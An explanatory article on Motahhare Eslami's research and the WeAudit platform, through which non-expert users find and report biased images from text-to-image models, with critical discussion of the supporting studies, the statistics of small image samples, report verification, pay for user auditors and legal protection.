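# Motahhare Eslami and WeAudit: everyday users auditing generative AI

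## Why ordinary users are asked to audit generative AI

WeAudit is a web platform and workflow that helps people without technical training find harmful pictures made by generative AI and report them to developers. Wesley Hanwen Deng, Claire Wang, Howard Ziyu Han, Jason Hong, Kenneth Holstein and Motahhare Eslami built it at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers text-to-image models, which make a picture from a written description, or prompt.

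When someone types "a nurse at work", the model has to fill in the nurse's sex, age and skin colour. A user can learn very little from one picture of a young white woman, but forty such pictures in a row look like a pattern, and a pattern can do harm by leaving people out or tying them to a stereotype. An AI audit therefore means repeatedly giving a system inputs and observing the outputs, without needing to see the code, to understand how the system behaves and what harm it might do.

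Most auditors have been experts, such as researchers, activists, government agencies or a company's own staff. In user-engaged auditing, ordinary users, called user auditors, take an active part, often alongside those experts. Practitioners, the people in industry who build, evaluate or audit AI products as part of their job, then have to act on what the user auditors find.

### Eslami's argument

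Eslami is an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. According to *Motahhare Eslami*, a profile from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, her research aims to investigate the accountability of algorithmic systems and to help users, particularly those from marginalized communities, make informed decisions when dealing with them.

In her early work, Eslami studied a more basic question, whether people know that an algorithm is there at all. Eslamimehdiabadi, Rickman and colleagues (2014), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, studied social media feeds, where software chooses which posts a person sees. (Eslamimehdiabadi is a longer form of Eslami.) They observed that users are often unaware of these algorithms, and asked whether some insight into them would be useful. A person might conclude what the title says after seeing little of a friend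 in the feed, when the software had left out the friend's posts.

Eslami is interested in what users of generative AI can teach its developers. *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, the Block Center for Technology and Society's account of a conversation with her, argues that a small group of experts cannot audit these systems alone. The founders of today's AI platforms probably could not have predicted how many things people would do with them, from writing bedtime stories to producing whole slide decks. Users encounter biased content in ordinary use, and they are good at recognizing it because they are "experts in use cases, not just algorithms".

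It is hard to dispute that a small team will fail to foresee some uses of a product with millions of users. The claim that ordinary people are good at spotting the resulting harms needs empirical evidence, and the Block Center presents it as a preliminary finding, without figures. The research that preceded WeAudit does provide figures.

### What users find when someone asks them to look

Users were auditing algorithms before any researcher invited them to. Twitter users suspected that the site's photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. They tried it on various pictures, posted evidence and counter-evidence, and built on one another's tests. Apple Card holders uncovered gender bias in the card's credit limits. In 2021 Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos, Eslami and Holstein named this activity everyday algorithm auditing and analysed several cases to draw lessons for platforms that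 might support it.

Such cases are good evidence that expert audits miss problems, but it is hard to judge from them how reliably users find problems, because nobody hears about the suspicions that were never confirmed.

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, tested this more directly with 23 people. Each participant first spent about an hour searching Google Images while telling the researcher what they noticed and why it struck them. Some of the searches had known skews. "Thug" brought up mostly Black men, and a search for a librarian brought up mostly white women. Participants typically noticed the biases the researchers expected, but they also noticed others. Many pointed out that the wedding pictures showed no disabled people, a bias the researchers had not had in mind.

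Participants then kept a diary for 14 days. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports of possible bias or harm, covering gender, race, age, religion, body type and other topics. They found 86 by actively searching and the other 74 during everyday use, which fits Eslami's point that users come across these problems just by using the systems.

Seventeen of the 23 participants drew on their own background, people they knew or the media to guide their searching. A participant who described themselves as plus-size noticed the narrow range of body types in pictures of a "group of people". An Indian participant could tell immediately that the wedding pictures were wrong for India. An outside expert might have found either problem, but only after thinking to check for it.

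The same reliance on experience made the findings uneven. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant concluded that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Ten people found it hard to tell whether a bias was present at all. Seven took the search results as information about the world; one of them saw many women in a set of pictures and assumed that the field must be mostly female. Only 77 of the 160 reports both tied the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful, so a company that received them all would have had to do a lot of sorting.

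Some of that sorting went better in groups. DeVos and her co-authors held four workshops in which three to five participants went through the reports together. One group, looking at a possible gender bias in YouTube's recommendations, asked, as an engineer would, whether the user had personalized ads switched on and what they had searched for before. In another group, a participant suggested that a suspicious set of earring pictures might have been one company's advertisement.

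I would rate the strength of this evidence as below moderate because no group of experts did the same tasks.

The study therefore shows that ordinary people can find a lot, but not how much of it experts would have missed. The volunteers also did not represent the general public. Nobody who signed up called themselves very conservative, and the study had half as many men as women even though the researchers invited every man who filled in the form.

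### What companies ran into

Some companies were already trying to involve users in auditing. Twitter, for example, ran a bias bounty on its cropping algorithm in 2021. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had experimented with involving users. They worked through possible designs for audits and reports with 11 of the practitioners.

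The practitioners' reasons were close to Eslami's. Ten of the 12 had tested products inside their own teams and kept finding that a small group of developers had the same blind spots. One, who worked on language products, said nobody on the development team spoke the language in question.

Practitioners had trouble both recruiting and guiding user auditors. Six found it hard to tell which groups of users mattered most for a given product, and six relied heavily on personal networks or past users, so they struggled to reach communities they did not already know. User auditors misunderstood tasks or left out details that teams needed, so eight practitioners wanted better ways to guide them. Six worried that guidance would teach users to think like the company, leaving little reason to ask them.

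Practitioners also had to decide how to use the reports. In ordinary crowdsourcing, a company pays many people to label data and can take the majority answer, discarding the person who always disagrees. One practitioner observed that in an audit this person may be the one who matters, as when auditor number 39 notices a problem in a sentence that everyone else, unable to see it, considers inoffensive. Yet all 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to persuade leadership and colleagues. When one brought "a complex story" to developers who wanted a percentage, a product manager called it distracting and counterproductive.

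The interviewees already believed in the method enough to try it, so we can't estimate from their answers how common it is in industry. The interviews are more convincing as evidence of what goes wrong, because enthusiasts had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

### Other routes to the same end

*MonitrLLM* (2026), a paper on community-centred evaluation of language models, describes the move toward participatory and community-led audits as a key shift in human-computer interaction research. WeAudit is one product of that shift, and IndieLabel, from a group based mainly at Stanford, is a useful contrast.

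Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, wanted non-technical people to be able to audit a whole system without labelling thousands of outputs by hand. In their tool, IndieLabel, a user labels a small number of examples. The tool then uses collaborative filtering to predict how that user would label the rest of the test set, based on the individual labels other people gave to the system's training data. The user can see where these predictions differ from the system's outputs, look at likely errors and write a report. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) identifies the audited system as Perspective API, a widely used content-moderation tool.

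Seventeen non-technical participants reproduced problems that formal audits had found and raised underreported ones. For instance, the model under-flagged veiled forms of hate and over-flagged slurs that marginalized communities have reclaimed. This is stronger evidence than individual complaints because it includes an estimate of how far each problem extends. But the method needs a fixed set of items and existing labels from other people. A text-to-image model makes new pictures for every prompt, and nobody has labelled them in advance, so users have to find the cases and explain them.

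A parallel effort in Britain starts earlier in a system's life. For *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026), Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and ten co-authors held design workshops on two health-related predictive applications, with seventeen participants according to the technology news site DIGIT. The participants named possible impacts missing from existing lists of AI harms, but they needed help with the audit itself, especially with measuring impacts. Four years earlier, DeVos and her co-authors had similarly found that participants noticed a great deal but often could not tell whether a bias was really there.

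### The study that shaped WeAudit

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) began *WeAudit* with a formative study, a small study that designers run to find out what a system should do before they build it. Deng is the first author, and the paper lists Hong, Holstein and Eslami as equal contributors. The preprint came out in January 2025 and the journal version in October.

The team asked 11 people aged 18 to 80 to think aloud while they tested Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and three rough prototypes of an auditing tool. Ten were new to text-to-image tools. The team also interviewed seven practitioners, because a report can satisfy the person who wrote it and still be useless to an engineer. The sample is too small to estimate how common a difficulty is among users at large, but designers can still learn from it where beginners get stuck.

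The design goals from these sessions had to serve both users and practitioners, and the earlier studies help explain the resulting workflow. In the 2022 study, one participant remarked that the weddings on Google Images all looked Western only after spotting a single picture from another culture. The contrast made the pattern visible, and WeAudit likewise has users compare outputs. Practitioners had said that a flag alone was not enough and that they needed to know why a user objected, so a WeAudit audit report records what the user saw, why it may be harmful and to whom.

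Beginners need examples of what to try. Google's autocomplete gave participants in the 2022 study ideas for searches, whereas newcomers to a text-to-image model typically start with an empty box. WeAudit offers worked examples, which are past findings with the prompts, the images and the reason they may be harmful. But people tend to look for things similar to what they have just been shown. After the "thug" task, participants tried "criminal" and "police", although they also tried unrelated searches such as "Chinese food". If every newcomer sees the same example, developers may get many reports about one stereotype and none about another. To counter this, WeAudit uses social augmentation, a display of which groups and harms other user auditors have reported on and which they have neglected.

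If nobody checks reports, practitioners receive vague or mistaken ones along with the good ones, but a simple vote would reject reports of harms that only a minority recognizes. WeAudit's verification step instead asks other people whether a report is clear and whether they understand why the person who wrote it finds the output harmful, so they can approve a report without agreeing with it. This protects minority views better than a vote would, but perhaps not fully, because outsiders may struggle to understand a harm that only a small group recognizes, however clearly someone explains it.

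## Finding a harmful image and reporting it in WeAudit

WeAudit organizes an audit as two linked loops. In the first, Investigate, a user tries prompts and studies the images. In the second, Deliberate, users work out whether a finding is harmful, and to whom, partly with other people's help. Deng and colleagues divide the work into six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. Users can move back and forth between these, for example by generating more images halfway through a report or trying new prompts after reading another user's comment. One person can do the first four activities alone, and Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, kept those four when they added AI assistance.

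### From a pair of prompts to a suspicion

One pair of prompts in the WeAudit paper is "Indian people" and "Pakistani people". A user who types only "Indian people" gets a handful of pictures and has little to judge them against. More than a billion people fit that description, so almost any picture looks acceptable.

WeAudit therefore lets the user enter two prompts and see the two sets of pictures side by side. Suppose the prompts differ only in nationality, and the first set shows smiling families in bright clothes while the second shows stern men in a dusty street. A user might see nothing wrong with either set alone, but on seeing both would probably wonder why changing the nationality also changed the people's mood, who they were with and how wealthy they looked.

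A good pair of prompts differs in only one respect, and these two differ by a single word. If the user had compared "Indian people at a wedding" with "Pakistani people", the wedding could have explained the smiles.

However, comparing two sets of images can miss what both leave out. If both show only young people without visible disabilities, the user has to think of age or disability unprompted, which is the difficulty that comparison was meant to ease.

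WeAudit also keeps a history of the prompts a user has tried. Our user might go on to "Indian doctor" and "Pakistani doctor", find little difference, and return to the first pair to look again at the clothes and backgrounds. Without a record, they would rely on memory, and people tend to remember striking sets of pictures better than dull ones. The dull sets are also evidence, because they show how often the suspected pattern did not appear.

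WeAudit provides 50 worked examples for newcomers who may still not know which words to swap. Readers can learn both a topic and a way of reasoning from an example: choose a contrast, look for what changed, and ask who might suffer from it. WeAudit uses a rule to vary the topics so that users don't keep seeing the same kind of bias, but every example shows a harm that someone has already found.

Social augmentation, which shows what other user auditors have covered and neglected, is a second way to spread users across topics. A user who sees many reports about gender and few about religion can decide to try religion next. Leaving the choice to users is sensible because they might know nothing about an assigned topic, but it also means they can ignore the display.

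### From a suspicion to a report

After noticing a difference, the user has to decide at the reflection stage whether it misrepresents, demeans or leaves out anyone. The difference may be harmless, as when a model accurately shows that people in two countries dress differently.

The report form breaks that judgment into separate questions. The Block Center for Technology and Society contrasts this with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in products such as ChatGPT. An engineer can't tell whether a thumbs-down on the Pakistani pictures means that the faces were distorted, that the street was ugly, or that the user wanted a cartoon.

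First, the user describes what they saw. In the illustration, they might write "five of the six Pakistani pictures show poor, unsmiling men, while the Indian ones show families", which someone else can check against the images. The user then explains why the output may be harmful and to whom, for instance that it presents Pakistanis as poor and threatening. It helps to keep the two answers separate because a reader may accept the description but disagree about the harm.

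The form also has a question about what a fixed output would look like, and users may disagree on the answer. If a model draws nearly every nurse as a woman, one user might want equal numbers of men and women. Another might want the proportions found in real hospitals, where most nurses are women. A third might be content if men appeared occasionally. All three could call the original pictures biased, but an engineer would need to do something different for each.

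Users attach tags for the affected group and the type of harm, so that other people can sort and count the reports. They can also use checkboxes to add information about their own identity. This can help a practitioner understand how the user noticed the problem, since DeVos and her co-authors found that people drew on their own backgrounds when searching. But it could also mislead a practitioner, who might give too little weight to a sound report because the user doesn't belong to the affected group, or treat one member's view as the whole group's.

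### What 45 students did with it

Deng and colleagues tried the system with 45 students in two classroom groups of 15 and 30. After a 10-minute introduction, the students audited Stable Diffusion 2.0 for 40 minutes, then completed a survey and had a group discussion. Stable Diffusion 2.0 dates from 2022 and is no longer current, so the biases the students found may not appear in newer models. The findings about the auditing tool should stay relevant for longer.

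The students filed 164 reports, between three and four each. On average, they took more than 12 minutes to file the first one, nearly a third of the session. They also explored about five sets of prompts for every report, so they were looking beyond the first results. The slow start could be due to careful thought, difficulty with the interface or waiting for pictures, and the average doesn't show which.

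The students spent 82.6% of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 74% of their reports were based on comparisons. They clearly found the page worth returning to, but it is less clear that comparing made them more productive. About 17% of the time went on other pages, while 26% of the reports were not based on a comparison, so those reports may have been faster to produce. They may also have concerned more obvious problems, and a student could have spotted a fault in one set of pictures while using the comparison page. To know whether the page helped, we would need to measure what people found with and without it.

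The result for worked examples looks stronger at first. The number of examples a student viewed had a correlation of 0.769 with the number of reports they filed per prompt explored (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). One explanation is that the examples taught students to recognize harms, so fewer of their prompts produced no reports.

There are other explanations. Keener students may have both read more examples and written more reports, in which case the examples need not have helped. Or students may have tried prompts similar to the ones they had just read, found the same bias, and reported it, which would raise the number of reports without adding much to what developers know.

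The third is that reports per prompt is a ratio, so it can rise when someone tries fewer prompts. In a 40-minute session, reading examples leaves less time for typing prompts. A student who files four reports from 20 prompts scores 0.2. If they spend half the session reading examples and file three reports from 10 prompts, they score 0.3, although they have found less. The correlation does not rule this out.

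A better test would randomly assign students to versions of WeAudit with and without the examples, then count the distinct, well-supported harms each group found. The WeAudit study had no comparison group of this kind. Such studies are feasible, because Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues did a similar comparison in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*. They had 60 people audit an image-captioning model, each using one of three interfaces, including a basic one as a baseline.

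Social augmentation had a more modest effect. It nudged 12 of the 45 students toward neglected topics, which is respectable for an optional display. Yet the reports remained concentrated on race, gender and stereotyping. Of the 205 tags for affected groups, 76 were for race and 65 for gender, together 69%. Stereotyping accounted for 93 of the 167 tags for types of harm.

This concentration has several possible causes, and we can't separate them using the tags. Stable Diffusion 2.0 may have handled race and gender worse than other subjects. Both are also easier to see in a picture than religion or sexuality, which may not be visible at all. Students had probably already heard more about racial and gender bias in AI than about, say, the portrayal of rural people. The display may also have had few reports to show, if most students in a session were still preparing their first. There was no comparison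 group without the display, so we don't know whether the reports would have been even more concentrated if students hadn't seen it.

The team first tested WeAudit with students in a classroom study and planned to evaluate an improved version with a broader population. This order is reasonable, since a designer would want to find the confusing parts of a tool before taking it to people who are harder to recruit. Still, the evidence so far comes from people who are used to learning new software and writing explanations for others. Albashiti (2025), in an open review of the paper, argued that user auditors should be representative in gender, nationality and occupation. Albashiti also asked whether WeAudit's features would carry over to other kinds of generative AI. Comparing two sets of long written answers would take far more work than comparing pictures side by side, which people can do at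 a glance.

Unlike users outside the classroom, students in a class have set aside 50 minutes. The Block Center describes plans to offer users money, like the "bug bounties" that companies pay for reports of security flaws, instead of relying on unpaid volunteers. Payment might bring in people who would never audit for free, but it might also encourage them to file many easy reports. The classroom study provides no evidence about which effect would be larger.

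It is unclear whether the public can use WeAudit today. The paper announces a planned launch. In 2025 a redesigned web app, credited to Deng and colleagues with Zhiyuan Chen and Mufei He as designers, won a silver prize in the NY Design Awards. The app has badges, leaderboards and a research dashboard, and it lets users compare models, an idea that Kunzler Maldaner, Hong and colleagues (2025) developed in a separate tool. Neither the award entry nor the Block Center's account gives a public address for it.

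### How much a few pictures can show

WeAudit gives users a small sample of images for each prompt, six according to one student's comment. The tool in the formative study generated eight. In samples this small, a striking pattern can appear by chance alone.

Suppose a model shows men and women equally often and each picture is independent of the others. The chance that six pictures all show men is one half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64. The chance that they all show women is the same, so the chance that all six show one gender is 2 in 64, or about 3%.

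The 1/32 chance of a set that is entirely male or entirely female adds up when a user auditor tries many prompts. Over 20 independent prompts, the chance of avoiding such a set is (31/32)^20, or about 53%. The user therefore has a 47% chance of seeing at least one, even if the model has no gender bias. If the user reports that set and forgets the other 19, the report will look convincing. With eight pictures per prompt, the 47% chance drops to about 15%.

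Comparing two prompts does not remove the problem. If the same unbiased model generates six pictures for each of two prompts, there is about a 15% chance that one set will have at least three more women than the other, for example five against two. Over five such pairs, the chance of at least one gap that large is about 55%. Age, clothing, skin tone, facial expression and background give users further chances to notice an accidental pattern.

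Small samples can also hide real biases. If a model draws men 80% of the time, a set of six pictures will show only men about 26% of the time. About 34% of the time, at least two of the six will show women, and a user may well conclude there is nothing to report.

A striking set of pictures therefore suggests a hypothesis to test. Our user could decide in advance what to count, run the same prompt again, and count every new picture, including any that don't fit the pattern. With that decision made beforehand, even one repeat is quite informative. Suppose the first six pictures were all of women. An unbiased model, which draws women half the time, would produce six more women in only 1 of 64 repeats, while a model that draws women 95% of the time would do so in about 74% of repeats.

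Some reports don't need retesting, because a single degrading picture can hurt the person who sees it even if the model rarely produces another like it. Retesting matters when the complaint is about a pattern, as most complaints about stereotypes are.

A firm estimate of a pattern requires many more images. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) followed a preregistered plan to analyse 1,344 images, equivalent to 224 sets of six, generated by DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion at two different times. Few volunteers would do this for every suspicion, but a company can generate and count a thousand images fairly cheaply once a user has pointed out what to look for.

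## Checking, discussing and acting on users' reports

No company will generate a thousand images to check every complaint, so someone has to decide which audit reports deserve that effort. In WeAudit, other users first verify the reports and discuss them in a forum, and practitioners then decide which ones to investigate further.

### Verification without a right answer

WeAudit asks verifiers only whether they understand a report's complaint, not whether they agree with it, because harm has no "ground truth". A company that pays people to label photographs of cats and dogs can check their work by including some photographs whose answers it already knows. Reports of harm can't be checked this way. Two sensible people can agree on every detail of a set of pictures, including the number of unsmiling men, and still disagree about whether the set demeans Pakistanis.

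Deng and colleagues paid 84 crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to verify reports. On average, 80.35% agreed that the harm was understandable, which is a good result given that students wrote the reports in limited time after a ten-minute introduction. When verifiers disagreed, the most common reason was unclear writing. This is fairly easy to fix, either by having the author rewrite the report or by adding a question to the form about the missing detail.

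We can't tell from an average how the disagreement was spread across the reports. If each report didn't make sense to one reader in five, all the reports are reasonably clear. But if four reports in five made sense to everyone and the rest made sense to nobody, a practitioner would want to know which ones failed and why.

Verifiers also can't tell a real pattern from a chance one by looking at the same six pictures, because they will understand the complaint either way. Someone still has to run the prompt again to see whether the pattern recurs.

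In a few cases, the most serious failures, every researcher understood the harm but most of the verifiers did not. The verifiers may have missed it because few of them belonged to the affected group. Of the 45 students who did the auditing, 31 were Asian, compared with 11 of the 84 verifiers.

A report could easily miss the people best placed to understand it. If five of the 84 verifiers, chosen at random, read each report, roughly 49% of reports would reach no Asian verifier. "Asian" is also a very broad label. If only three of the 84 had a Pakistani background, about 83% of reports would reach none of them. Even when one of them did see a report about Pakistanis, the other four readers could outnumber them.

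Another possible explanation is that the researchers, who study AI bias for a living, filled in a missing step in a badly explained report without noticing. To test this, someone would have to show the same reports to members of the affected groups who have no research background.

Whichever explanation is right, a developer who kept only high-scoring reports would discard some of the reports that user auditing is meant to collect. The verifiers' reasons for disagreeing may not help much, because a reader who lacks the background to see a harm could easily blame how the report was written.

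WeAudit has two features that could reduce the problem. In the forum, someone who recognizes the harm can explain it to those who don't. The identity checkboxes on the report form can show that the author belongs to the group concerned, which may make readers think again before dismissing the report. Both features depend on people being willing to speak up or disclose something personal, and neither adds members of the group to the pool of verifiers. It would probably work better to use the report's tags to find a few verifiers from the affected group and look at their answers separately, though this would cost more and might be slow for a small group.

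Other researchers using crowds to audit AI face the same difficulty. *Responsible Crowdsourcing for Responsible Generative AI* (Deng, Yurrita and colleagues, 2024) proposed a workshop to produce a research agenda and best practices. The proposed topics included ensuring that marginalized voices are heard.

### What the forum added

Verifiers only judge a report, but users in the forum can change what it is about. For example, a user might report that the pictures of Pakistanis show stern men in a dusty street, and a Pakistani commenter might point out that the men's clothes are Afghan. The complaint would then include a confusion between two countries, and an engineer would look for a different fault in the training data.

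Over three weeks, 17 users wrote 62 comments on 43 reports. That is a respectable amount of voluntary discussion, but it was thinly spread. The students had filed 164 reports in class, so at least 121 drew no comment. The 43 reports had only 19 comments beyond the first on each, so at least 24 of them had just one comment, which can be useful but isn't much deliberation.

Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had filed only one or two reports, while the class average was between three and four. Some people may prefer responding to findings over looking for them. Others may have felt they had contributed too little in the 40-minute session and made up for it later. Judged only by their number of reports, these seven would have ranked among the platform's least useful members.

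This matters for recruitment because people who find it tedious to invent prompts, or unpleasant to look for insulting pictures of their own community, could still help by explaining what is wrong with a picture someone else found. But the comparison included only nine people, so it would be unwise to build a platform around the idea that commenters and reporters are different types of people.

### What practitioners made of the reports

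Deng and colleagues then interviewed ten industry practitioners who work on generative AI. The practitioners thought the reports contained insights a team could act on, but also named several things that were missing.

One was a severity rating, because a tag such as "stereotyping" covers both a slight shortage of female engineers and a picture that equates a religion with terrorism. A team with limited time needs to know which it has received. A scale from one to five would be easy to add to the form, but users would have to agree on what each number means. People who have suffered from a stereotype may also rate it as more severe than people who haven't, so averaging the ratings would raise the same problem as verification.

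Practitioners also wanted a concrete use case. A set of images showing only female nurses might do little damage on a birthday card but could put men off applying if a hospital used it in a recruitment campaign. The students were testing a general-purpose model with whatever prompts occurred to them, so they often had no particular use in mind. A company auditing its own product could give users one, but this might steer them away from uses the company had not thought of.

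The practitioners had good reason to ask for tools to help them read many reports. At the students' rate, a thousand users would produce about 3,600 reports in one session. Reading them at two minutes each would take one practitioner about 120 hours, or three working weeks. Sorting by tag would help only a limited amount, because more than two thirds of the tags for affected groups are for race or gender.

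Practitioners were interested in using expressions of surprise to decide which reports to read first. A user might write that they had never expected a harmless prompt to produce such a picture. This is a sensible clue, because developers may also have failed to foresee a result that surprises users. But surprise depends on the person. A woman who has seen engineers drawn as men all her life may report another set of male engineers without surprise, while a man who has never thought about it may be astonished. A team that sorted reports by surprise would put his above hers.

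The evidence that the reports were "actionable" is that practitioners who know the work thought they could use such reports. They were judging reports about a model that the researchers had chosen, outside their own product work, so they did not have to find an engineer's time, defend the request to a manager or risk delaying a release. Their judgment is worth knowing before building a larger system, but the study did not follow any report through to a fix, and many things a team could act on never become priorities.

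### What users put in and get back

The students explored about five sets of prompts for every report they filed. Developers cannot see most of that searching, which Deng and colleagues discuss as invisible labour.

An invented example shows what this could mean for pay. A company pays $3 per report. Each set of prompts takes three minutes to try and study, and each report takes five minutes to write. A user who tries five sets per report spends 20 minutes on each report, 15 of them searching, and earns $9 an hour. A more adventurous user who tries ten sets before finding something unusual earns about $5 an hour. Someone who tests for a well-known stereotype and finds it with the first set earns $22.50 an hour.

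Paying per report would therefore reward people most for telling developers what they already know. It would also give nothing to users who searched carefully and found no problem, even though developers can learn from that too. The forum's active commenters would have earned very little.

An hourly rate would pay users for the time they spend searching, but a company would then want a way to tell careful work from idling. It might pay a modest hourly rate plus a bonus for previously unreported harms, using WeAudit's existing display of neglected topics to set the bonus. Nobody has tested this on WeAudit, and users would probably find ways to make old findings look new.

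Eslami's team hopes to pay users under a system modelled on bug bounties and is examining what fair pay would be. According to the Block Center for Technology and Society, security bounties usually go to people with specialist skills, while the team's planned framework is meant for people without technical training. The Block Center compares this with Wikipedia, where volunteers do the work. It considers volunteer auditing valuable to the public but warns that it can exploit unpaid labour.

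For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools. Some had the same worry and warned of "participation washing", in which an organization invites affected people to take part mainly so that it can say it did. They called for compensating participants fairly and letting them help develop systems as well as audit them.

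Users may also gain something other than money. Deng and colleagues sent a follow-up survey four months later, and 15 of 17 respondents reported that their awareness had changed. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of responses as 19.) This is more encouraging than the same answer on the day would have been, because four months is long enough for passing enthusiasm to fade.

But people who reply to a survey four months after a class are likely to be those who remember it fondly. If none of the students who didn't reply had changed, the figure would be 15 of 45, or a third. The students may also have learned about AI bias from the news or other courses in the meantime. And people can say they are more aware of bias without being better at spotting it. A stronger test would be to show the same AI-generated pictures to former participants and to similar students who hadn't taken part, and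 see which group noticed more.

### Who decides what gets fixed

Even if users find an unfamiliar harm, other people understand it, and a practitioner reads a clear report, the company can still do nothing. It may also fix whatever would look worst in the press, and sorting reports by surprise would help it do that, since people share surprising pictures. In the 2023 industry interviews, one practitioner said that which issues a company addressed was all about users' "yelling power".

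When a company fixes a problem only to protect its public image, the people in the pictures still benefit. The objection is stronger for harms that are dull, familiar or confined to a group that includes few of the company's customers, because user auditors can document those harms carefully and still give the company no new reason to fix them.

Better auditing software alone will not solve this, and software has received most of the attention. Ojewale and colleagues examined 390 audit tools. At least 300 helped people set standards or measure a system's performance. Fewer than 50 were for discovering harms, fewer than 15 for advocacy, and only two for communicating the results. WeAudit helps fill the gap in tools for discovering harms, and its reports help communicate the results.

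WeAudit does much less to support what happens afterwards. One of the auditors in those interviews argued that people designing an audit should think as much about the consequences and penalties that follow as about the audit itself. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that auditors publish concrete demands, such as a recall or a product update, because earlier research found that demands strongly affect how companies respond. Users' answers to WeAudit's question about what a fixed output would look like could be a starting point for such demands, but users can't attach a deadline to them.

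Deng and colleagues recognize the imbalance and point to collective action that doesn't depend on the company. Their models are two sites for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers use Turkopticon to review the people who hire them, and they used WeAreDynamo to organize campaigns. Turkopticon's reviews can help workers avoid bad jobs even if every bad employer ignores them.

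User auditors have less leverage. They are scattered across many products, and a company that never asked for their reports will hardly notice if they stop sending them. Their main leverage is publicity, so they would need somewhere to publish. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports among the tools they surveyed. Stanford HAI has suggested that third-party platforms could host user audits for whole communities. Such a platform could also record which companies had responded. Security researchers already have a workable compromise, in which they tell the company first and publish if it misses a deadline.

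People who audit without a company's permission also need protection from that company. To find out whether a model produces degrading pictures, a user may have to type prompts that break the company's rules, and the company can close the user's account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool through which volunteers donated data. Facebook first suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed away from that claim after the Commission called it inaccurate. Several auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they also feared the broad wording of American anti-hacking law.

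Deng and colleagues' second reply is therefore a legal safe harbour, a promise that someone who follows certain rules will not face punishment. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies commit to shielding good-faith, public-interest research from legal action if it follows established practice for disclosing security flaws, and to not terminating the accounts used for it. Companies would not be the sole judges of good faith, since a company could otherwise withdraw the protection when a finding embarrassed it.

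A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper by 34 authors, proposed a fuller plan. It includes a standard flaw report, legal language for companies to adopt, bounties, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer affected. The centre would be useful for findings like WeAudit's, because a stereotype in one image model may well appear in its competitors. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers currently report a flaw to only one developer, or to nobody.

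Lawmakers have been slow to adopt the protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI in seven American states, four of which had become law. The bills create no offence for researchers, but they also lack a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. The review concerns people who use AI to test the security of other systems, so it doesn't settle the legal position of someone looking for biased pictures. Still, the bills were a natural place to protect outside testers, and legislators left out even the narrower protection for security research.

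Companies have moved further on hiring outside auditors. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. A hired auditor may see internal documents that users cannot, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

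Even compulsory audits can miss what matters to the people affected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

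## Later tools: several models side by side, and help from AI

People can type anything into a text-to-image model, so even a very large group of user auditors will try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Deng and colleagues also thought WeAudit's comparison page might not work well with large numbers of pictures, which could make it hard for auditors to look through the results.

AI could help by suggesting prompts and sorting pictures. Deng and colleagues left it out of WeAudit because earlier studies had identified risks in using generative AI for auditing, but they proposed adding it cautiously later. According to the Block Center for Technology and Society, Eslami's research has since entered a new phase in which AI systems help audit other AI systems while people still make the decisions.

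### One prompt, four models

WeAudit's comparison page changes the prompt, while MIRAGE keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. The user picks up to four of thirty text-to-image models, and each makes eight pictures. Comparing models could reveal some omissions that WeAudit's comparison can miss, for example if one model draws old people and the others don't.

In *Seeing Twice* (2025), Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues tested MIRAGE with 15 volunteers aged 18 to 76. Everyone started with the prompt "a fancy dinner party", then chose two of their own. While the pictures loaded, they explained why they had chosen the prompt and what they expected to see. They looked at one model's eight pictures first, then at all 32.

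Four participants said they inspected individual pictures when they saw one model's output and looked for general patterns when they saw output from four. (The abstract says "most participants", but the findings mention only these four.) One participant asked for pictures of an intern working in Pittsburgh. In the first model's pictures, they noticed only that everyone was outdoors. When they saw all four sets, they noticed that darker-skinned interns wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes.

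User auditing is meant to produce findings like this, but mixing models makes them harder to interpret. Suppose one model drew only dark-skinned interns on building sites and another drew only light-skinned interns in offices. Skin colour would correlate with type of work across all the images on the screen, even though neither model had varied the work by skin colour. An engineer would have to check each model separately.

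Six of the sessions were in Portuguese or Chinese, and some bilingual participants found that English prompts produced more accurate pictures. A team that tests only in English would miss this. The study doesn't measure the size of the gap, but the finding is worth investigating further.

Participants also began to give the models "personalities", such as cartoonish or colourful. They based these impressions on three prompts, or 24 pictures per model, and their impressions conflicted. Several people praised one model for its quality and variety, while another participant found it the least culturally diverse.

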